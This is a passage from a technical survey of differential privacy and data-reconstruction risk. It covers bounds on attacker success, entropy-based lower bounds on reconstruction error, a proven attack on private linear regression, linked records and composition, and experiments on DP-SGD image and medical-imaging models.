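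success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Take a release with ρ = 1.05, which implies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The three methods limit the attacker's success as follows:

| Baseline | From ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ | From ρ = 1.05 | From the exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | no limit | 28% | 19% |
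| 1 in 2 | no limit | no limit | 93% |

The release is the same in every column, but the figures differ for two reasons. A single pair (ε, δ) contains very little information about the curve. A Rényi guarantee, as Kaissis and colleagues note, does not correspond to a hypothesis test, so using one as an intermediate step loses accuracy.

The last row can be improved further for secrets with only two possible values. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) derives a separate bound for this case. With even odds and Gaussian noise, the attacker's success rate is at most Φ(√(ρ/2)), or 77% at ρ = 1.05. At ρ = 1 the bound is 76%, which is exactly the share of HIV bits that the attack with Hadamard queries recovered at that budget, so this bound can't be lowered either. Two releases with the same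 advertised ε = 8 can therefore give very different protection. An attacker can guess a yes/no attribute correctly 99.97% of the time under randomised response, but at most 77% of the time under Gaussian noise. Even 77% is a serious leak, since random guessing succeeds 50% of the time, and the bound rises quickly with the budget, reaching 98% at ρ = 8.

The pair (ε, δ) does not fully determine how well a release resists reconstruction. Kaissis and colleagues compared settings of DP-SGD with the same ε and δ but different sampling rates. At a baseline success rate of 1 in 10, the upper limit on reconstruction success was lower when each step used a tenth of the data than when it used nine tenths. The two settings have the same δ at the reported ε but different δ at other values of ε.

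#### One formula for three attacks

Kulynych and colleagues show that 1 − f(κ) also limits attribute inference and re-identification. They model re-identification as singling out, where the attacker must produce a description, such as "a left-handed cellist born in May", that fits the target and none of the known records. To rule out trivial descriptions, they allow only those that would fit a small share w of the people the target might be, so the baseline is at most w. The proof assumes only that someone makes a guess from the output and then checks it against the target, which is true of all three attacks.

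They prefer to report the attacker's advantage, meaning the success rate minus the baseline. Taking the largest advantage across all possible baselines gives a single number without assuming anything about what the attacker already knows. For the state-level results of the 2020 US Census, released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard analysis limits this worst-case advantage to a little over 99 percentage points. The Rényi bound limits it to 73 points, and their own bound limits it to 52.

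For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the advantage below 0.001 percentage points. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker guessing whether a given person has the disease would be right 99.99% of the time by always answering no, and even publishing the raw data could add only 0.01 percentage points. For rare traits, a more useful measure is the share of sick people an attacker could identify at a given rate of false alarms. The curve f also gives this measure. At ρ = 1.05, a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people could flag up to 19% of the sick ones.

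Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher can make a release look safer by assuming too low a baseline. Even before seeing the release, an attacker who knows a patient's age and postcode can guess the diagnosis more accurately than one who knows only how common the disease is.

In their comparison, the tighter bounds let publishers add about 20% less noise for the same limit on risk. When GPT-2, an early language model, was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, with the worst-case advantage held to 15 points, the better calculation alone raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. To limit reconstruction with even less noise, *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the Gaussian bound to a weaker guarantee, which covers only replacing a record with another within a chosen distance of it.

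### An entropy bound for every zCDP release

These results left two gaps. The baseline κ is hard to compute for real data because nobody can write down the probability that a note falls within some distance of a guess. It was also unclear whether budgets well above d are dangerous, though budgets well below d are safe for spread-out data. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues addressed both gaps in September 2026.

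Their first theorem replaces κ with the differential entropy of the target,

h(x) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

which is large when the probability density p is spread out and small when it is concentrated. Let x be the target's d-dimensional vector and x̂ the attacker's reconstruction. Let x′ be x rescaled so that its mean squared length is d. For every ρ-zCDP release and every attack,

E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x‖² ≥ (1/2πe) · exp((2/d)(h(x′) − ρ)).

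The left side is the relative error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an attacker who always guesses the zero vector.

The proof limits how much information about the target can reach the attacker, then shows that an accurate reconstruction would need more. The first step is to let α fall to 1 in the definition of zCDP, which turns the Rényi divergence into the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the mean of the privacy loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions for any two possible targets is therefore at most ρ.

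The next quantity is the mutual information between the target and the output, which measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the target. It equals the average divergence between the output distribution for one particular target and the mixture of the output distributions for all targets. Because the divergence is convex, the distance to a mixture is at most the average distance to its components. Each of those distances is at most ρ, so the mutual information is too. The attacker computes x̂ from the output and from records that carry no information about the target, and computation cannot create information, so

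I(x; x̂) ≤ ρ.

It remains to connect information with error. Mutual information is the entropy of x minus the entropy that remains once x̂ is known. What remains is uncertainty about the error vector x − x̂, and its entropy is at most that of a Gaussian vector with the same mean squared length D, because no distribution with that mean squared length has higher entropy. This gives

I(x; x̂) ≥ h(x) − (d/2)·ln(2πe·D/d).

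Combining the two inequalities and solving for D yields the theorem.

If the coordinates of the target are independent standard Gaussians, the entropy is (d/2)·ln(2πe) and the constants cancel. The relative error is then at least

exp(−2ρ/d).

With 768 coordinates, this is 99.7% at ρ = 1, 77% at ρ = 100 and 14% at ρ = 768. For Gaussian targets in 20 dimensions, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues find their bound tighter than the one they derive from the work of Balle and colleagues. The same is true for targets spread uniformly over a ball, except when ρ/d is close to zero.

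The theorem limits the average error, so it doesn't by itself exclude a few very good reconstructions. An average relative error of 77% would result if the attacker recovered 23% of the targets perfectly and learned nothing about the rest. The bounds on the probability of success cover that possibility better.

The target must also be independent of the other records, which is doubtful if the attacker already holds several notes about the same patient. The relevant entropy is then the uncertainty that remains given those notes. The target also needs a probability density, which yes/no answers and text do not have. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, handle discrete data by adding a little artificial noise within the proof, and obtain similar entropy-based bounds for DP-SGD that a developer can compute before training.

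### A matching attack on private linear regression

To show that budgets far above d are dangerous, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues constructed an attack and proved that it works. The publisher fits a linear regression, which predicts a label y from a vector x using weights θ, to n records. The method is output perturbation: train to completion, then add Gaussian noise once to the finished weights. Two measures keep the sensitivity finite. The publisher limits how strongly one badly predicted record can pull on the weights, to a threshold C, and adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that discourages large weights. If no record is longer than R, replacing one moves the weights by at most 2RC/(λn), so the publisher needs noise with variance

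σ² = 2R²C² / (λ²ρn²).

Like the attack on published regression weights, this one relies on the gradient being zero where training stops. The contributions of the known records, the penalty and the target therefore sum to zero. The attacker can compute the first two and negate their sum to get the target's contribution. In a linear regression, this contribution is the target's vector x multiplied by a single number, the capped prediction error. Without noise, the attacker would therefore learn the exact direction of x, unless the model predicted the target's label perfectly.

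The attacker has only the noisy weights, so the attacker carries out the same calculation with those and rescales the result to length R. Noise in the weights becomes noise in the calculated gradient, magnified by a factor of order n. Its total length is then around C·d/√ρ when the entries of x are of ordinary size, while the target's contribution has a length of around C·√d. The number of records has cancelled out, because the publisher sized the noise to hide one record's influence, and that influence shrinks with n at the same rate. Dividing one length by the other and squaring gives a relative error of at most a constant times

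d/ρ.

The theorem holds with high probability if n is at least of the order of d, the penalty isn't too weak and C is small compared with the random variation in the labels. These settings also gave good predictions in the paper's tests, so a publisher might reasonably choose them. The attack doesn't determine the sign of x, but for an image this only leaves a choice between the picture and its negative.

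Together, the theorems show that the transition occurs at ρ ≈ d. No attack can reconstruct a high-entropy target when ρ is far below d, and this attack succeeds when ρ is far above d. Above the transition, the lower and upper bounds on the error do not match. At ρ = 10d, the lower bound for a Gaussian target is about two parts in a billion, while the upper bound guaranteed for the attack is a constant times one tenth.

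The impossibility result applies to every ρ-zCDP release, including noisy averages, noisy embeddings and networks trained with DP-SGD. The proof that the attack succeeds covers only linear regression with output perturbation, and it assumes the attacker knows all the other records and the training settings. The theorem does not protect a deep network trained with ρ far above d, but nobody has proved that an attacker can reconstruct its training data. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues list private gradient descent, non-linear models and less informed attackers as open problems.

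A simple attack is enough against the hospital's file of individually noised embeddings. If every vector has length 1, the squared length of the noise is about 2d/ρ, and an attacker who shrinks each row by the right factor has a relative error of 2d/(2d + ρ). This error is 67% at ρ = d and 2% at ρ = 100d, so here too the ρ needed for accurate recovery scales with d.

The regression attack was tested on synthetic data with 10 to 10,000 dimensions and on ImageNet photographs of elephants and pandas. The photographs were shrunk to various resolutions, from 12 to 12,288 numbers per image. At each setting, 2,160 photographs were used for training and six targets were attacked. On both kinds of data, the attack went from failing to succeeding at ρ ≈ d, and the curves of error against ρ/d coincided for different image resolutions. The stated ρ covers the privacy loss from training each model but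 not from choosing the training settings.

### Effective dimension

Because the coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, the vectors may vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose all the records lie in an s-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that both theorems then hold with s in place of d, so the transition moves from ρ ≈ d to ρ ≈ s. The lower bound uses the entropy of the target within the subspace. The attacker, who knows the subspace, projects the reconstruction onto it, which removes the noise in the other d − s directions and cuts the relative error to the order of s/ρ.

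A budget that looks safe for the number of coordinates may therefore be far too large. If the hospital releases its 768-coordinate embeddings with a budget of ρ = 768 per vector, an attacker who treats all directions alike is left with a relative error of 67%. But if the embeddings vary in only 30 directions and the attacker knows which, projecting onto them reduces the error to about 7%. To keep the error at 67%, the hospital would have to reduce the budget to ρ = 30, which makes the noise in every coordinate about five times as large.

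The attacker can estimate the subspace from the other training records. The experiments did this with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. With synthetic data in 1,000 dimensions that lay close to an s-dimensional subspace, the error depended on ρ/s.

The test on natural images used frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. The training set had 8,000 images, and the reconstructions were projected onto between 10 and 1,000 principal directions. The curves for different s again lined up when plotted against ρ/s, except with very few directions. With 10, for example, the error stopped falling however large the budget was, because so few directions don't contain enough of the picture. Photographs have no exact dimension s. With a small budget, an attacker can recover a blurred version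 from the strongest directions, and a larger budget adds finer detail.

The proof caps the total information about a record at ρ nats, whether that information describes the whole record or a single attribute. At ρ = 100, the cap is about 144 bits, which is far too little to specify 768 independent coordinates accurately but as much information as the answers to 144 yes/no questions with even odds. If the harm lies in revealing a diagnosis rather than the exact vector or the full text, the hospital has to set its budget by the few bits needed to encode the diagnosis.

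Measuring s on the hospital's own vectors may suggest a larger privacy budget than is safe. Principal component analysis finds only flat subspaces, but the vectors an encoder produces from real notes may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than any flat subspace that contains it. An attacker with a good model of clinical notes might be able to exploit that surface. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave the case of curved surfaces open.

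## What the guarantee leaves open when the attacker has background knowledge

An attacker's model of clinical notes is auxiliary information, and no privacy budget limits how good it is. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Meeting that goal would have made such auxiliary information harmless. Statisticians came to define disclosure in the same way. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) quotes a definition under which a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine a record more accurately than before.

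### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal

Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that this goal cannot be achieved. Suppose that people's exact heights are secret, and that an attacker knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once someone publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker can work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database. Adding a little noise to the average only makes the attacker's figure slightly less exact.

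The general proof relies on a helper who knows the whole dataset and gives the attacker a hint. A useful release must contain something its readers couldn't predict, and the hint depends on this. Suppose a hospital is about to publish its number of flu admissions, and outsiders don't know whether the number is odd or even. The helper says either "this patient has HIV if the number is even, and not if it is odd" or the reverse, whichever is true. Because odd and even are equally likely, the hint tells the attacker nothing about the diagnosis until the hospital publishes the number, which then reveals it.

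For a secret y that is ℓ bits long, the helper needs ℓ unpredictable bits. Let w be the list of answers that readers will learn from the release. The helper picks a random seed s and applies a randomness extractor, a function that condenses a partly predictable string into a shorter, almost random one, to get

r = Ext(w, s).

The hint consists of s and y ⊕ r, which is y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. y ⊕ r looks like random bits to anyone without the release, but a reader of the release can compute r and undo the flips.

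Noise complicates this, because the helper can't predict the exact output, and one wrong bit in w would give the attacker the wrong r. The helper therefore runs the publisher's method itself to get a typical noisy output, computes r from that, and adds error-correcting information to the hint. The attacker can then recover the same r from any output close enough to the helper's. This also works on a differentially private release that is accurate enough to be useful.

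Dwork and Naor (2010) give a fuller version of the proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* and admit that this attacker is "arguably contrived". They argue that the database's usefulness is itself the obstacle to preventing disclosure. Encryption can keep a message from an eavesdropper because only the intended reader has the key, but the researcher and the attacker both read the same published database.

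### Learning about a population and leaking a record

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's absolute goal with a relative one. It guarantees that any consequence of the release would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been left out.

The standard illustration is a study showing that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer reads it and raises the premium of a participant it already knows smokes. By Dalenius's standard, the study has violated this participant's privacy, since the insurer now knows more about their risk of cancer. But the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion if the participant had not taken part. Suppose the study has ε = 0.1, and that without this participant's record there is a 95% chance of a result that leads to a higher premium. With the record, the chance is between 94.5% and 95.5%.

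By contrast, if the insurer could work out from the published tables that this participant already had a tumour, that fact could only have come from the participant's own record, and DP limits how much the release can reveal about it. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by recomputing the release without the target's record and repeating the attack. If the attack works equally well, the attacker is inferring something from the population, but any extra success with the record included is leakage.

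One objection is that the smoker pays higher insurance premiums whether or not he took part in the study. Similarly, a hospital could train a classifier with DP to detect alcohol dependence from routine notes, and an employer who obtained an employee's note could run the classifier on it. This would harm the employee, and no choice of ε would prevent it, because the hospital built the classifier to make exactly this kind of inference.

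Defenders of DP reply that withholding one record would not have helped the employee, and that hiding the pattern from employers would also hide it from doctors. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, distinguishes "secrets about you" from "secrets from you", and DP protects only the latter. This is a good answer to a patient deciding whether to take part. But whether the hospital should publish the classifier depends on who will use it and what the law lets them do with it. The same distinction underlies the dispute over whether the US Census Bureau reconstructed people's records or merely inferred them.

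### Linked records

A person's own data is harder to separate from everyone else's when records depend on each other. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives an example inspired by a 2011 paper by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala. Ada and her son Byron are both thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer is evidence about Ada's health, so if both join, the survey will contain two records with information about it.

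Suppose the survey uses randomised response with ε = 1, and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ada has the disease. A yes from Ada raises this to 73%. If Ada and her son Byron always have the same status, a yes from Byron as well raises it to 88%, as high as a single answer at ε = 2 could raise it. If their statuses match only 75% of the time, the two answers raise it to 81%.

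This doesn't contradict the bound on an informed adversary's belief, because that attacker already knows Byron's status and learns nothing from Byron's answer. An attacker who starts out knowing less can learn more from the survey.

Researchers disagree about whether DP therefore assumes independent records. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) describes the original guarantee as meaningful only for such records. Tschantz and colleagues argue that it needs no such assumption if it is read as a causal statement. If an experimenter changed Ada's answer, the probability of any result would change by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely Ada and Byron are related. If the experimenter could instead change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, Byron's answer might change too, and the factor could be as large as e^(2ε). The e^ε limit therefore covers the effect of Ada's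 answer but not the effect of her health. Both sides accept the mathematics, but a patient who wants to keep a diagnosis secret probably cares about whether others can learn it, not just about the effect of one row in a table.

Text collections contain many linked records. For example, doctors paste paragraphs from old notes into new ones, so one sentence about a patient may occur in many notes. If k records contain the same secret, an attacker can compare datasets that differ in all k records. Such datasets are k single-record changes apart, and each change can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε, so the budget for the secret is kε. With Gaussian noise on a sum, k copies move the sum up to k times as far, which is why the budget for a group of k records is k²ρ.

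The table shows how quickly two fairly strict budgets weaken. In both cases the attacker starts with even odds on a yes/no secret.

| Records containing the secret | Highest belief, ε = 0.5 per record | Highest success rate, Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.1 per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 59% |
| 2 | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The factor k² applies when the copies add up before the publisher adds noise, as in an average or a gradient. If the hospital instead adds separate noise to each embedding, an attacker can average the rows of k identical notes. This reduces the noise only by a factor of √k, so the budget is kρ.

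The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest remedy as multiplying the sensitivity by the number of linked records, so 20 linked notes require 20 times as much noise. Other methods add less noise by modelling how strongly the records depend on each other. But *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that calibrating the noise for arbitrary dependencies is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, and that implementations have only handled very small releases. Deleting duplicates lowers k, but the hospital has to find them first, and relatives' records remain linked.

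No particular group size k separates a family's secret from a fact about the population. The link between smoking and cancer is a pattern across thousands of records. Dwork and Naor write that they want to reveal facts about large groups, so the protection has to disappear as groups grow. A hereditary disease shared by eight relatives falls between a family secret and a population fact, and the publisher has to decide whether to protect it.

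### Separate releases about the same people

If a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy each publish a release with ε = 3, and all three releases include the same patient, the patient's total budget is 9 by composition. This holds even if the organisations don't know about each other, provided they draw their noise independently. Someone still has to track the total, however, and none of the three is in a position to do so. The budget also adds up when a single publisher makes repeated releases. If the hospital issues its file of noisy embeddings every month with fresh noise, an attacker can average twelve versions of each row. If each file has a budget of ρ, the budget for the year is 12ρ.

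A release without DP has no finite privacy budget to add to the total. If the hospital publishes exact counts that reveal one patient's HIV status by subtraction, a DP release the next month can't undo that. DP guarantees only that the later release adds little to what the attacker already knows.

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released about 166,000 synthetic records of births in 2014, drawn from a noisy statistical model of the real records, with a total privacy budget of ε = 9.98. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attaxonomy* that the ministry and the Central Bureau of Statistics also publish annual birth statistics without DP, including totals for every attribute and some pairs of attributes, at a coarser resolution. The privacy budget limits what the synthetic records add to these statistics, but not what all the publications reveal together.

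### Attackers who know less than everything

Cummings and colleagues also make the opposite complaint, that the informed adversary is far too strong to help anyone choose ε in practice. The designers of the Israeli release had no established method for choosing ε. They kept it as low as they could while meeting their accuracy targets, and capped the total at 10 because that was in the middle of the range used in earlier deployments, although those involved quite different data.

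*Attaxonomy* proposes describing realistic attacks first and then asking what ε does to each. Its taxonomy divides an attack into three roles:

- The crafter sets the scene. Are the dataset and the target the worst possible ones, or random draws from a population? Is the unit of privacy an event, a person or a group?
- The attacker has a goal, some knowledge of the population, some knowledge of the particular records, and some degree of access, which ranges from asking a model questions to interfering with its training.
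- The evaluator chooses the measure of success and the baseline.

For the birth data, Cummings and colleagues describe three plausible attackers, none of whom knows every birth except the one they are targeting. Each of Israel's four health organisations has complete records for its own members and might try to reconstruct everyone else's. A chain of baby shops can guess a child's sex and birth date from purchases, and might want to know how many children the mother already had. A curious neighbour has no records.

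A new theorem covers the neighbour's case, in which the attacker knows the distribution from which the records were independently drawn, sees the release and guesses one record. For a target picked at random from the dataset, the guess succeeds with probability at most e^ε·κ, where κ is again the baseline. If the guess counts as a success when it matches anybody in a dataset of n people, the bound is n·e^ε·κ. The factor n appears because the attacker in effect gets n tries. Even with no release, guessing a record that has probability 1/n under the distribution matches somebody about 63% of the time when n is large.

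These limits are weak at the Israeli budget. At ε = 9.98, e^ε is about 21,600, so the bound for a random target is informative only if the most common record accounts for fewer than one in 21,600 births. With six coarse attributes, it is probably more common than that. For the bound on the easiest target to be informative, κ would have to be below about one in 3.6 billion.

The limit for a random target is also the same one that Balle and colleagues proved for the informed adversary. The proof assumes that the attacker knows all the other records and then applies their theorem, so the limit is no tighter for a neighbour who doesn't know those records.

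Relying on an attacker's ignorance can be dangerous. Cummings and colleagues describe a program that publishes one record in full if all the others are zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. A randomly drawn dataset almost never triggers it, so it is safe on average. But an attacker who could fill the rest of the database with zeros would get the remaining record every time. Outsiders can add text to a collection scraped from the web much more easily than they can add births to a national registry. The definition of DP covers such cases because it allows for a strong adversary.

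### Bounds for a particular guess

In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Marika Swanberg and colleagues criticise both reconstruction robustness and the bounds in *Attaxonomy* for taking their baseline from the most common record. They replace this baseline, κ, with p, the probability that the attacker's particular guess would fit a fresh draw from the same distribution. For pure DP, the probability that the guess is right then has the same bound as the belief of an informed adversary whose initial belief is p. This bound holds for every output, whereas the earlier reconstruction bounds hold only on average over outputs.

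For the hospital where one stock sentence appears in 2% of notes, the older bound gave no protection at ε = 8. The new bound allows a success rate of up to 98% when the attacker guesses the stock sentence, but only up to 0.3% when the guess is a note that would turn up once in a million.

The bound also covers attacks on many people at once. If the targets are independent, the chance that the attacker guesses at least k of them correctly is no higher than the chance of getting at least k heads from independent coin tosses, one per target, where each coin lands heads with the highest probability the bound allows. Suppose 10,000 patients each have one yes/no secret, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and ε = 1. Random guessing would get about 5,000 right, while the attacker would expect at most about 7,310 and would almost never get more than 7,450.

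Swanberg and colleagues used the framework to find the largest ε that sufficiently protects each kind of secret. They measured the attacker's advantage as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, and limited it to 5% for the most exposed secret, with δ = 10⁻⁵. For random nine-digit numbers, the largest ε is 17.8. For names in a public collection of emails from the company Enron, it is 2.37, because the surrounding text often suggests the name. For nine-digit passwords, it is 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. Testing models with random numbers will therefore underestimate the risk to common secrets.

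Actual attacks tend to fall short of these limits. In one test, the attack used noisy counts for combinations of three attributes, released with ε = 1, to guess the sex of each of the 100 people in a dataset modelled on a US household survey. Guessing from the prior got 56% right and the attack got 65%, while the bound allowed 84%. Weak attacks may explain part of such gaps, but the bound is also loose for skewed secrets. Even an optimal attack on an idealised Gaussian release stayed below the bound for passwords and names, though it almost reached the bound for uniformly random secrets.

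The hospital should be careful about choosing a large ε on the strength of these bounds. They assume the targets are independent, but copied notes and relatives' records are not. They also require the publisher to estimate p, and p rises if an attacker gets a better language model or finds a similar note elsewhere. Swanberg and colleagues warn that their results could create false confidence and should not become a general excuse for weaker protection.

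### What attackers have relied on

Attackers have used five main kinds of background knowledge, and DP already allows for most of them.

| Background knowledge | How it helps an attacker | Does DP allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder | The attacker embeds candidate texts and compares them with the release | Yes, if the publisher protected the embeddings; private training of the encoder is not enough |
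| The data distribution | It gives better first guesses and shows which directions contain mostly noise | Yes, but DP limits only what the release adds to a guess, not how good the guess already was |
| The other records | The attacker subtracts them from a total, or uses them to learn about a linked record | Yes for subtraction; for k linked records, only with a budget of kε or up to k²ρ |
| Other releases | The attacker combines them or averages out their noise | Yes if they all have DP, since the budgets add; there is no limit on what releases without DP reveal |
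| The form of the noise | The attacker calculates which records best explain the output | Yes, the method can be public as long as the random draws stay secret |

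## Experiments on models trained with differential privacy

If the hospital publishes its encoder's weights but keeps the vectors private, it can protect the training notes with DP-SGD, but it must choose a privacy budget. The theorems leave a wide gap between budgets that are certainly safe and those at which a proven attack exists. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap by attacking trained models. Most have used images, because anyone can see whether a reconstructed image resembles the original.

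The experimenter usually picks one record as the target and trains the same network on it and the other records, once without differential privacy and once at each of several values of ε. An informed adversary gets the trained model and the training code, and tries to guess the target. The experimenter repeats this for many targets and plots the average error of the guesses and the accuracy of the model against ε. A publisher hopes to find a range of ε in which the model is accurate and the guesses are bad.

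### Attacks on small image classifiers

Balle and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Their attacker takes thousands of stand-in images and, for each one, trains a model on the known records plus that image. The attacker uses the resulting pairs of weights and images to train a second network, which takes a model's weights as input and outputs the image that was added to the known records. The attacker then gives this network the weights of the real model.

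The attack's guesses had a mean squared error of about 0.005 per pixel against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without differential privacy, compared with typically about 0.03 for the most similar other image. The attack still beat that baseline when the attacker could see only the model's output scores for 500 images. It failed when the attacker didn't know the model's random starting weights, even with 500 models for each stand-in image. A hospital that fine-tunes a public encoder would not have this protection, because anyone can download the encoder's starting weights.

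Training the classifier with DP-SGD made the attack on MNIST fail, even at values of ε large enough that the classifier lost almost no accuracy. At small values of ε, the second network still produced realistic but wrong digits.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) showed in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that the 2022 attack was far from the best possible. They let the attacker see every noisy gradient as well as the final weights, which the guarantee of DP-SGD already allows for. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records and searches for an image whose gradients would match what is left. The new attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. At large values of ε, its error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the 2022 attack.

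Hayes and colleagues then gave the attacker a shortlist of candidate images that includes the target. For each candidate, the attacker computes the clipped gradient at every step, takes its dot product with the leftover noisy gradient, and sums the results over all steps. If all gradients have length C after clipping, the true target scores C² per step on average, while a candidate whose gradients point in unrelated directions scores about 0. The noise gives each step's score a standard deviation of σC². Over T steps, the target's total is therefore √T/σ standard deviations above zero. When every step uses the whole dataset, this equals √(2ρ), which also appears in the bound for Gaussian noise.

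With ten candidates, this attack came very close to the theoretical maximum on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 10 and 100. At those values of ε, the classifier was 61.9%, 89.1% and 91.3% accurate, compared with 93.9% without privacy. An attacker who has narrowed the target down to a few possibilities can therefore do about as well as the theorems allow, so a publisher should treat the bound as the actual risk. The accuracies overstate what private training alone achieves, because the network was first trained on ImageNet without privacy and DP-SGD trained only its last layer.

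The attack results also confirmed that ε alone does not determine the risk. At ε = 4, the attack picked the right candidate out of ten about 15% of the time when each training step used 1% of the data, and about 32% of the time when each step used nearly all of it.

### Medical images at very large budgets

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, asked how large the privacy budget can be if the publisher only wants to stop reconstruction by an attacker who has no access to the dataset. They trained models from random weights on three collections: RadImageNet, with over 1.3 million scans; HAM10000, with about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions; and MSD Liver, with 131 CT scans on which the model has to mark the liver and any tumour.

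For the first two collections, the table gives a correlation score (0% for random guessing, 100% for perfect predictions). For the third, it gives the overlap between the predicted and true tumour. The very large budget was ε = 10¹² for RadImageNet and 10⁹ for the others.

| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Very large ε | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
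| HAM10000 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| MSD Liver, tumour | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

On the small datasets, models trained with conventional privacy budgets performed very poorly. At ε = 8, the liver model could hardly find tumours, so it would be useless to a clinic. With very large budgets, the models performed almost as well as those trained without differential privacy.

The attacker in these tests was a dishonest server in federated learning, where hospitals keep their data and send gradients to a central server. The server chose a network that copies the input image into its gradient and asked for one image at a time. Without noise, it recovered practically every image perfectly. It recovered none at any privacy budget in the table, including the very large ones. An image counted as recovered if its structural similarity to the original (a standard score for how alike two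 images look) was above 80%. At the very large budgets, the theoretical limit on a worst-case attacker's success was 100%.

A privacy budget of 10¹² still adds enough noise to hide an image from this server. The server receives the image, scaled down to length at most C, plus noise with standard deviation σC in every pixel. In the RadImageNet attack σ was 0.054, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels the noise vector is about 12 times as long as the scaled image's maximum length. The privacy bound is calculated for a different attacker, who holds the original scan and only has to match it to the gradient. That attacker can quite easily identify a known image under this much noise.

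Many attackers fall between these two, because they don't have the scan but know what scans look like. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker this knowledge through a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. The attacker takes the noisy image extracted from the gradient, starts the diffusion model at the step that matches the image's noise level, and runs the remaining steps. This improved reconstruction significantly, and the size of the improvement depended on how closely the diffusion model's training images resembled the target. In one example, a privacy budget that hid the fine details of a face still revealed high-level attributes of the person. The existing bounds predicted the effect of such knowledge poorly.

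In the preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), Ziller and colleagues warn that their result doesn't justify arbitrarily high budgets, because future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit. On MSD Liver, their attack began to work at ε = 10¹⁵, where it reconstructed 39% of the images to within 10% structural error. They also counted the budget per image. Some RadImageNet patients contributed several images, and the dataset doesn't record which images belong to which patient, so nobody can work out the guarantee per patient.

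### A guaranteed minimum error for a training run

Bourne and Allison (October 2026) calculate the smallest error that any attack could achieve. They assume an attacker who sees the weights after every training step and knows all the other records and the distribution they came from. The calculation combines how much information training leaks about one record with how much uncertainty there was about that record beforehand.

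In each step of DP-SGD, the target enters the batch with probability q and, if it does, shifts the noisy sum of gradients by at most the clipping threshold. The worst case can be described by a single number, measured in units of that threshold. If the target is not in the dataset, this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the target is in the dataset, the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions limits how much the step can leak, and summing it over all steps gives a total of γ bits. This total depends only on q, σ and the number of steps, so a developer can compute it before training, regardless of the network's size and design.

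The totals are small. For a classifier trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, γ is 0.05 bits at ε = 1, 1.8 bits at ε = 8, 5.1 bits at ε = 16 and 13.3 bits at ε = 32.

The uncertainty is harder to measure because each face consists of 12,288 numbers, and 44,000 sample faces are far too few to estimate the entropy of a distribution in that many dimensions. Bourne and Allison therefore rotate the coordinates so that each new one mixes all the directions in which faces vary, split them into blocks of at most 32, and estimate the entropy of each block. Their estimator tends to underestimate the entropy, which weakens the final bound but keeps it valid. They also subtract a margin for sampling error so that the bound holds with 95% confidence.

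Together, the two quantities give a minimum error by the same kind of argument as the entropy bound for zCDP. Bourne and Allison express this minimum as a percentage of the error from guessing the average image, which is the best guess without the model. At 100%, an attacker with the model can do no better than that guess.

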